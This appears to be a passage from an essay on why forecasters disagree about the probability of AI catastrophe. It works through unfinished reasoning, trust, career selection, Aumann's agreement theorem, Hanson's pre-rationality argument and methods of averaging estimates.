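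The second finding is harder to explain by priors about AI, because participants were estimating each other's forecasts, which were a matter of fact, after months of discussion together. People who overestimated how many others shared their worry may not have taken in how much disagreement there was. But some error of this kind is reasonable, because a person who is unsure what others think can use their own opinion as a clue.

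Both findings are about people with high estimates. People with low estimates get no more feedback about 2100 than anyone else, so the same habit could be keeping their estimates low. The habit is also hard to recognise from what people say about themselves. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, some scholars whose beliefs hadn't shifted cited strong evidence for their original hypothesis. A careful Bayesian could give that answer, and so could someone seeking confirmation.

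### Reasoning that people haven't finished

Bayes' rule describes someone who has worked out everything their beliefs imply. Real people haven't, so their estimates can differ in a way that looks just like a difference in priors.

Suppose Ines and Omar agree that powerful AI has a 90% chance of arriving this century, a 30% chance of then having dangerous goals, a 20% chance of overpowering people if it does, and a 20% chance of killing everyone after that. Ines has multiplied these figures and says 1.1%. Omar hasn't multiplied them and says 0.1% because that feels about right. Their odds differ by a factor of 11, or 3.4 bits. Omar could close this gap by multiplying the figures, without either of them learning anything new about AI, though anyone who heard only the two totals would probably blame their priors.

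Instead of moving to 1.1%, Omar could decide that one of his four figures was too high. The arithmetic doesn't determine which belief he should give up. The skeptic who worked through Carlsmith's premises faced the same choice and compromised by halving their forecast.

Very small probabilities may be especially unreliable in this way. Karger told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events. A figure like Omar's 0.1% may mean little more than "very unlikely".

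Thinking for longer, without new evidence, should change people's estimates only if they hadn't finished reasoning. Some participants in the 2023 study did change in this way. One concerned participant told Rosenberg and colleagues that their estimate had gone from 21% to 18% mainly after thinking "a bit more deeply" about regulation, which they had more or less left out of their original model. News about regulation may have prompted the thought, so the change may not have come from reasoning alone.

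Two cruxes give a clearer sign, because participants answered them differently after an hour than after ten minutes. The concerned group's median shifted by 1.5 bits on one, and the skeptics' by 2 bits on the other. Slight changes in the wording may explain part of this, but both shifts are several times as large as the change in either group's overall median during the eight weeks.

If unfinished reasoning explained most of the gap, people who thought for longer should end up closer together. There is little sign of this. The skeptics' median barely moved, although the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study. Eighty hours may be far too short for such a large question, and nobody knows how long would be enough. So far, unfinished reasoning explains some extremely low estimates well, such as the one that rose by 6.6 bits during the study, but it explains less well why two groups of careful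 people finished 7.7 bits apart.

### Trust in different experts

Few people can check every argument about AI themselves, so most rely on others. In their 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group expected to learn most if experts of its own kind changed their minds. The concerned also expected to learn something if superforecasters became more worried, but the median skeptic expected to learn nothing if alignment researchers became less worried.

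The comparison is a little unfair to the skeptics, because researchers who halved their estimates would only be moving towards what skeptics already believed. A fairer question would have been how skeptics would respond if researchers they had considered calm became alarmed.

Differing priors can also cause a difference in trust. Suppose Vera puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% and Hugo puts it at 1%. Both hear a researcher they know nothing about say that a catastrophe is coming. At first, both think there is a 50% chance that the researcher is reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that the researcher does no better than a coin flip.

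| | Vera | Hugo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of catastrophe at the start | 80% | 1% |
| Chance that the researcher is reliable, before the statement | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the researcher is reliable, after the statement | 60% | 18% |
| Correct Bayes factor of a second, independent warning from the same researcher | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Bayes factor if they simply apply their new level of trust | 2.8 | 1.3 |

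The first warning has a Bayes factor of 2.3 for both Vera and Hugo, so it leaves their odds gap unchanged. But Vera now trusts the researcher much more than Hugo does, because the warning fits what she already believed. A second warning should also count equally for both. Hugo's distrust comes entirely from his low estimate, so if he discounts the second warning because of that distrust, he counts the estimate twice. Vera makes the opposite mistake if she gives the warning extra weight. Together, these mistakes would widen the gap by 1.1 bits.

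Trust is therefore a separate explanation only if people make mistakes like these, or if they trusted different people before they had any views on AI. If trust does explain the gap, people will change their estimates when someone they trust does, even without hearing a new argument. The participants in 2023 said they would do this, but nobody has tested whether they do. The blogger who raised his p(doom) partly because he trusted superforecasters less is a partial example.

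Rosenberg and colleagues leave open whether people follow their peers because a peer's opinion is evidence or because disagreeing with friends is unpleasant. Researchers could test this by telling forecasters that their peers had changed their minds, then letting half the forecasters answer in secret. If discomfort matters, those who answer in secret should change their estimates less.

### Who goes into the field

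People who expect AI to be catastrophic have more reason than others to work on preventing it. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 young researchers are worried about AI, and 20% of the worried ones go into AI safety but only 1% of the rest do. The field gains 20 worried people and 9 others. About 69% of its new members are worried, compared with 10% of the original group, although nobody has changed their mind.

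Selection doesn't explain why those 100 people were already worried, and priors could well be the reason. But it can make beliefs people held before entering the field look like something they learned there. A high average estimate among safety researchers is therefore weak evidence that studying AI safety makes people worried.

In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts on other dangers were also more worried than the superforecasters. The median nuclear expert put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.074%, a gap of 2.9 bits, compared with 3.0 bits for AI.

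That similarity is hard to explain by a cause that applies only to AI, such as superforecasters not having absorbed the arguments about superintelligence. Selection could produce both gaps if people tend to specialise in the dangers that worry them most. Knowledge could also produce them if specialists in each field know of dangers that generalists overlook.

Career selection can also lower AI researchers' estimates, because people who think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone may refuse to help build it. Kestin and Soares mention this as one reason why those estimates might be too low.

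If selection explains the gap between professions, people who go into AI safety should already be more worried than their classmates before they study it. Field's survey and the tournament can't show whether they are, because their participants had already chosen their careers. Researchers could test this by asking students for their estimates before a first course on AI safety and again several years later. A difference before the course would suggest selection, but if it appeared only later, the more likely cause would be what the students had learned or the influence of their colleagues.

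## Whether reasonable people can keep different priors

Suppose Anna's 25% and Carl's 0.1% differ only because they started with different priors. That explains their disagreement but doesn't justify it. Carl could ask Anna why she started so high, and he might not accept "that's just my prior" as an answer. Whether he should depends on whether rational people can have different priors.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

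Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people must give an event the same probability if they meet two conditions:

- They have a common prior, which each of them updates by Bayes' rule.
- Their current estimates are common knowledge. Both know the two figures, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

They may have seen quite different evidence, and they needn't reveal any of it.

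Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Ada and Ben treat every bias as equally likely, so both follow Laplace's rule of succession. Each tosses the coin once in private. Ada gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Ben gets tails and puts it at 1/3. They tell each other only these numbers, but each can work out the other's result. Both now count one head in two tosses and say 1/2.

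If neither knows how many tosses the other made, they take longer to agree. Three heads in four tosses also give an estimate of 2/3, so Ben can't tell how much evidence Ada's estimate is based on. They have to exchange revised estimates, perhaps several times, but the theorem implies that the exchange will end only when their estimates are equal.

Common knowledge requires more than knowing each other's estimates. In another of Aumann's examples, restated here with cards, one of four equally likely cards (A, B, C or D) lies face down. Ada knows whether it is one of A and B or one of C and D. Ben knows only whether it is D. Each knows what kind of information the other has, and both want to estimate the probability that the card is A or D.

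The card is A, so Ada's estimate is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. They disagree even though each can work out the other's estimate. The theorem doesn't apply, because Ben thinks the card might be C, and if it were, Ada wouldn't know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

Now Ben says "one third" aloud. Ada already knew his estimate, so she repeats "one half". But if the card had been C, she would have learned from Ben's remark that it wasn't D, and her estimate would have fallen to zero. Ben can therefore rule out C, and he moves to one half as well.

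The proof is short. Let K be the narrowest fact that is common knowledge between them, and X the event they are estimating. K covers several things that Ada might have learned. Since her estimate is common knowledge, it must be the same figure, q₁, whichever of them she learned, so her average over all of K is also q₁. The same reasoning gives q₂ for Ben. If both use the prior p, then:

**q₁ = p(X | K) = q₂**

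With different priors, the same steps give q₁ = p₁(X | K) and q₂ = p₂(X | K), which can differ by any amount. Suppose that Ben, before seeing any flips, was as confident in heads as Ada would be after seeing eight heads in a row, so his starting estimate was 90%. After pooling one head and one tail, Ada would say 50% and Ben 83%. They would have no more information to exchange, and the theorem would give neither of them a reason to change their estimate.

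### What persistent disagreement reveals

Robin Hanson's *Rationality Requires Common Priors* describes a version that doesn't need the second condition, which may seem too artificial to matter outside a classroom. Suppose Anna expects Carl's estimate next year to be lower than her current estimate, and tells him so. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Carl will take the warning into account, and Anna can't still expect his estimate to be too low afterwards. Real people make such predictions easily. Anyone who has followed the AI debate would expect LeCun's estimate to stay below Yudkowsky's, however often each tells the other that he is wrong.

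So people like Anna and Carl must violate at least one of the conditions, but they may still share a prior. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes' rule, that they update only on truths, and that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Lederman constructs cases in which relaxing any one of these assumptions lets people with the same prior keep disagreeing openly.

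The assumption about updating seems especially doubtful for AI. Anna may think Carl dismisses anything that sounds like science fiction, and Carl may think Anna's friends have frightened her. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's abilities may still suspect each other of systematic bias. The skeptics and the concerned did not converge in 2023, which is consistent with differing priors but does not prove them, because such suspicions could also explain it.

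### The dispute over common priors

Aumann took the idea of a common prior from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. In 1976 Aumann conceded that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other do "disagree heartily". He thought this evidence was inconclusive because those people might have been biased, and by 1998 he was defending Harsanyi's view.

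Stephen Morris used the theorem to argue against common priors. In a passage that Lederman quotes, he reasons that people with common priors could never publicly disagree about anything. People who seem rational do so all the time, so he concludes that the assumption must leave out something important. Financial markets raise a similar problem. If a buyer and a seller have the same prior, the seller's willingness to sell is a warning to the buyer, and under the theory the two shouldn't trade merely because they have different information.

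Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, also asks why economists accept that people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both from each person's decisions. By this reasoning, if Anna can rationally care more about safety than Carl does, she can also rationally expect more danger than he does. Hanson answers that preferences and probabilities differ in meaning, because someone who calls a catastrophe unlikely is making a claim about the world, while someone who says they care little about it is describing themselves.

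Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, questions what a common prior represents. It could be what people believed at some actual time before they received their information. But Bayesian theory doesn't imply that they agreed then, and Anna never had a probability for AI catastrophe while knowing nothing. The prior could instead be a mathematical device for describing what people believe now, including their beliefs about one another's beliefs. In that case, Gul argues, the stage at which they supposedly shared a prior has no meaning.

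Aumann replied that the earlier stage could be hypothetical. If people with the same information always have the same probabilities, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule, then they have a common prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, objects that the first premise restates the common prior assumption. This seems right. Carl might accept Aumann's premise, but anyone who doubted that rational people must start with the same prior would reject it.

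Acemoglu and colleagues note that economists more often defend common priors by appealing to experience. This is the argument that shared data will outweigh people's starting points, and the weaknesses described earlier apply here too. It works reasonably well for car accidents but not yet for superhuman AI.

Hédoin considers another source of priors, membership of a community with a shared past. This could explain why starting assumptions tend to be similar among people in AI safety, and also among superforecasters. But members of one community have no obvious reason to adopt a prior that comes from another.

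Bayes' rule requires only that each person's own beliefs be consistent with one another. Morris and Gul make the stronger case on this point, so anyone who thinks Anna and Carl must share a prior needs to justify that with some further principle.

### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) offers such a principle. If you firmly believed that fleas sing, and then learned that an experimenter had given you this belief by physically altering your brain, you would probably think it irrational to keep it. Hanson argues that genes and upbringing can raise the same problem, because they too may give people beliefs for reasons unconnected with the truth.

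An ordinary Bayesian model can't represent this thought, because it fixes everyone's priors from the outset and nobody in the model can wonder where they came from. Hanson builds a larger model, in which each possibility combines a way the world might be with an assignment of priors to people. In one possibility, for example, AI causes a catastrophe, Anna gets a prior of 25% and Carl gets one of 0.1%. Hanson calls a person's probability distribution over these combinations a pre-prior. It represents what she would believe before learning anyone's prior, including her own. Hanson doesn't assume that everyone has the same pre-prior.

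He then proposes a pre-rationality condition. If qᵢ is person i's pre-prior and p₁ to p_N are the priors that N people receive, then for every event E:

**qᵢ(E | p₁, p₂, …, p_N) = pᵢ(E)**

In other words, if Anna starts from her pre-prior and learns who received which prior, she should arrive at the prior she received. That result doesn't depend on Carl's prior, so once Anna knows her own, she must treat his as giving no further information about AI.

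The main result follows from applying the condition twice. Suppose Anna and Carl are sister and brother, and their whole disagreement comes from a gene for pessimism that she happened to inherit and he didn't. For Anna, the condition requires:

- q(catastrophe | Anna gets 25%, Carl gets 0.1%) = 25%
- q(catastrophe | Anna gets 0.1%, Carl gets 25%) = 0.1%

But if Anna accepts ordinary genetics, she thinks the danger of AI doesn't depend on which sibling inherited the gene. The two probabilities on the left must then be equal, which would make 25% equal to 0.1%. Hanson's general corollary is that if someone thinks swapping two people's priors wouldn't change how likely an event is, both priors must give that event the same probability.

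Anna can keep both her 25% and the condition only if she believes that the swap makes a difference, and that catastrophe is 250 times as likely when she inherits the gene as when Carl does. Carl has to believe something equally strange about his own genes. Each must think that the process behind their own prior was correlated with the truth and that the process behind the other's wasn't, except where the two priors happened to vary together.

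A social circle can play the same role as the gene. Suppose a university, assigning rooms for reasons unrelated to AI, gave Anna housemates who worried about AI and Carl housemates who laughed at it. Anna can share with Carl the facts and arguments she learned from her housemates. Apart from that information, she also gained a readiness to expect disaster that she would have lacked in Carl's house, and that he would have had in hers. The same corollary applies to this difference. It applies less directly if Anna chose her friends because she was already worried, since we would then need to ask what first worried her.

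Cowen and Hanson, in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, suggest that typical disagreements come partly from random influences on belief and partly from each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. Sometimes a person has grounds for that belief. If Carl is a superforecaster, he could argue that he was selected for accurate instincts through years of scored forecasts. Hanson allows this kind of dispute about the origins of priors, and other people can check Carl's claim. So far the argument doesn't help Carl much, because accuracy in the 2022 tournament had no clear relationship with estimates of long-range risk.

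### Whether anyone has to accept a pre-prior

Abram Demski's *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* recounts an objection to pre-rationality from the computer engineer Wei Dai. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads 2/3 or 1/3 of the time. The robot gets 2/3, obeys every law of probability, and knows about the programmer's toss. If asked how often other coins would land heads had that toss gone the other way, it still answers 2/3, because one toss doesn't affect another. To answer 1/3, as pre-rationality requires, the robot would have to believe in a connection between the tosses that it knows doesn't exist.

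Dai concluded that the condition makes sense only for someone with a rational creator. Hanson answered that it only requires people to consider what they can learn from how they came to be. Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, shares Hanson's intuition. He thinks something is wrong with a robot that knows its belief came from an irrelevant coin toss and keeps the belief anyway, even if doing so breaks no law of probability.

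How the robot should respond is less clear. Hanson at first suggested that it replace its prior with whatever its pre-prior implies. Dai pointed out that this changes nothing, because the robot's pre-prior comes from its present beliefs and gives 2/3 again. He thought the robot might instead settle on 1/2, because the robot it could have been would reason the same way and reach the same number. Anna and Carl have no similarly obvious number to agree on.

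Hanson answered the wider complaint by saying that nobody should expect a complete recipe for becoming rational, and that theorists have to collect constraints one at a time. Demski partly agrees. He compares the pre-rationality condition to Nash equilibrium in game theory, which was valuable even though John Nash didn't explain how players would reach one. But he adds that it would count against the condition if nobody ever found a way to become pre-rational.

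Demski's own main difficulty is that no actual person has a pre-prior or uses one to decide anything, so it's hard to see why a rule about pre-priors should bind anybody. Hanson uses a pre-prior to represent beliefs people do have about how priors arise, such as a belief in the laws of inheritance. Anna can say whether she thinks AI would be safer if she had been born more cheerful. But she needn't accept the other half of the condition, that her cheerful self's low estimate would have been the right one to hold.

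Another participant in the debate argued that someone born in the Dark Ages would have had many foolish beliefs and would simply have been wrong, and that the possibility of having been born then is no reason to compromise with those beliefs now. Hanson accepted that anyone who thinks this way isn't pre-rational by his definition, but said he was addressing disagreement among people who all accept that none of them is crazy. Skeptics and concerned forecasters mostly accept this about each other.

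According to a comment under Demski's post, Yudkowsky holds that all justification has to stop somewhere. On this view, finding some bias in the process that produced a prior is not enough reason to drop it, because no chain of reasoning is completely free of bias. This is a fair reply to someone who demands that a prior have a perfect origin. It works less well when the only known reason two people's priors differ is a coin toss, because neither person can then point to anything that makes their own prior better.

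Dai also argued that the condition proves too much, because if Anna has to disown a prior that came from her genes, she should also have to disown her love of the outdoors, which came from them too. Hanson repeated his distinction between beliefs and preferences. Demski thinks people separated only by genetic chance can reasonably average their beliefs but not their values, though he admits that the line between beliefs and values is fuzzy.

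*Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives an example close to the case of temperament. A drunk programmer builds an AI with an "optimism" setting that runs from −100, which makes it constantly expect the end of the world, to +100, which makes it expect heaven. The programmer chooses the setting by hitting number keys at random. The AI learns to predict familiar things accurately, but the setting still affects its view of everything it doesn't know. Two such AIs with different settings could agree about tomorrow's weather and disagree widely about the year 2100, much like the two groups in the 2022 tournament. An AI that knew its setting was random would have good reason to discount it, but would still need some other way to decide how optimistic to be.

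### Whether evidence permits more than one credence

Philosophers discuss a more general version of the question that sets aside where a prior came from. Roger White, whom Lederman quotes, holds that a body of evidence supports only one rational attitude to any claim. Philosophers call this view the Uniqueness Thesis and its opponents permissivists. In a 2005 paper, White asked what the point of weighing evidence would be if it made belief and disbelief equally rational. In that case, he suggested, one might as well take a pill that produces one of them at random.

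Thomas Kelly defended permissivism in a 2014 exchange with White. Following William James, he pointed out that people have two aims when they form beliefs, to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. Someone who cares more about the first will accept a claim on weaker evidence than someone who cares more about the second, and both can be rational. This argument fits beliefs that people either hold or don't. It is harder to apply to Anna and Carl, because a person who fears error can express doubt through a middling credence, and a credence of 0.1% expresses confidence that the claim is false.

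Miriam Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) applies to priors shaped by temperament and social circles. In her view, people can have different standards for responding to evidence, and a rational person regards her own standards as a good guide to the truth. If the evidence permits more than one response, learning that she got her standards from her upbringing needn't make her less confident. Anna could then trust her own starting point, whereas Hanson thinks she would need a special story about its origin to justify that trust. But if Anna thinks the evidence supports only one answer, learning that her upbringing influenced hers may be a good reason to worry that she got it wrong.

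Reasonable disagreement doesn't settle whether rational people can keep different priors. Scientists can argue for decades, and jurors can debate a verdict at length, without agreeing or seeming irrational. Some people combine such cases with Aumann's theorem to argue against uniqueness. Lederman replies that this argument needs all of the theorem's hidden assumptions, so White could be right about uniqueness even if rational people often disagree in public.

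The answer may also depend on the subject. Lederman discusses a moderate view on which particular groups share a prior about particular questions, as scientists with similar training might about their own field. Astronomers could then be required to give nearly the same estimate for an asteroid strike, while AI forecasters would have more freedom. It is hard to say how much more. Almost nobody would call Anna irrational for saying 25% when the evidence supported 24%, but a standard that allows both her estimate and Carl's must allow odds that differ by a factor of 333.

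### What each answer asks of someone at 0.1% and someone at 25%

If Carl and Anna have a common prior and differ only in their information, they should pool it, and the result may be nowhere near the middle. Suppose that their private evidence is independent, both if a catastrophe is coming and if it isn't. Then:

**pooled odds = Anna's odds × Carl's odds / prior odds**

A common prior of 1% gives a pooled estimate of 3.2%. If the common prior was 0.1%, Carl's evidence has not changed his estimate, and he should move to 25%. If it was 50%, both have found evidence of safety, and they should end at 0.03%, lower than either of their current estimates.

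If Hanson is right and their priors differ only by chance, neither person can use that chance to justify keeping his or her figure. But his condition doesn't determine which probability they should share, since any single one would satisfy it, including 0.1% and 25%.

On White's view, at least one of them is wrong. Since it could be either, Carl should look for his own mistake as seriously as he looks for Anna's. If they have the same evidence and neither can find an error, Carl seems to have no good reason to assume that the error is hers. A permissivist can let them both keep their views, but then Anna has to stop treating Carl's 0.1% as proof that he hasn't thought about the subject, and Carl has to stop treating her estimate that way.

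People who decide to compromise between their estimates still have to choose a scale. Averaging Carl's 0.1% and Anna's 25% directly gives about 12.6%, while averaging the logarithms of their odds gives 1.8%. The direct average moves each of them by 12.5 percentage points, but in log odds it moves Carl by 7.2 bits and Anna by only 1.2. The log-odds average moves each by 4.2 bits, which lowers Anna's estimate by 23 percentage points and raises Carl's by less than two.

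A participant in the discussion of Demski's post doubted that averaging helps, because if everyone's priors came from rolls of a die, the average would be no better informed than a single roll. Another replied that averaging at least removes some of the random variation. Whatever the outcome, the squared error of an average probability can't be larger than the average of the individual squared errors. Averaging is therefore safer than choosing Anna's or Carl's figure at random, though someone who knew which of them was the better judge would do better to use that person's figure.

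One advantage of averaging log odds also came up in the discussion. The result is the same whether people average before or after they update. In the table's example, Anna and Carl both see evidence with a Bayes factor of 10.

| Method | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average before any new evidence | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Average first, then update | 59% | 15% |
| Update first, then average | 39% | 15% |

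This consistency is attractive, but it doesn't show that 1.8% is closer to the truth. Averaging log odds also gives estimates near zero a lot of influence. If Carl changed his figure from 0.1% to one in a billion, the average probability would barely move, from 12.6% to 12.5%, while the log-odds average would fall from 1.8% to about 0.002%. Even if he couldn't tell those two small numbers apart in practice, switching from one to the other would cut the joint estimate by a factor of about 1,000.

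The choice can determine whether a policy is justified. A safety measure that is worth its cost only if the probability is above 10%, like the one in the earlier cost-benefit example, is justified at 12.6% but not at 1.8%.
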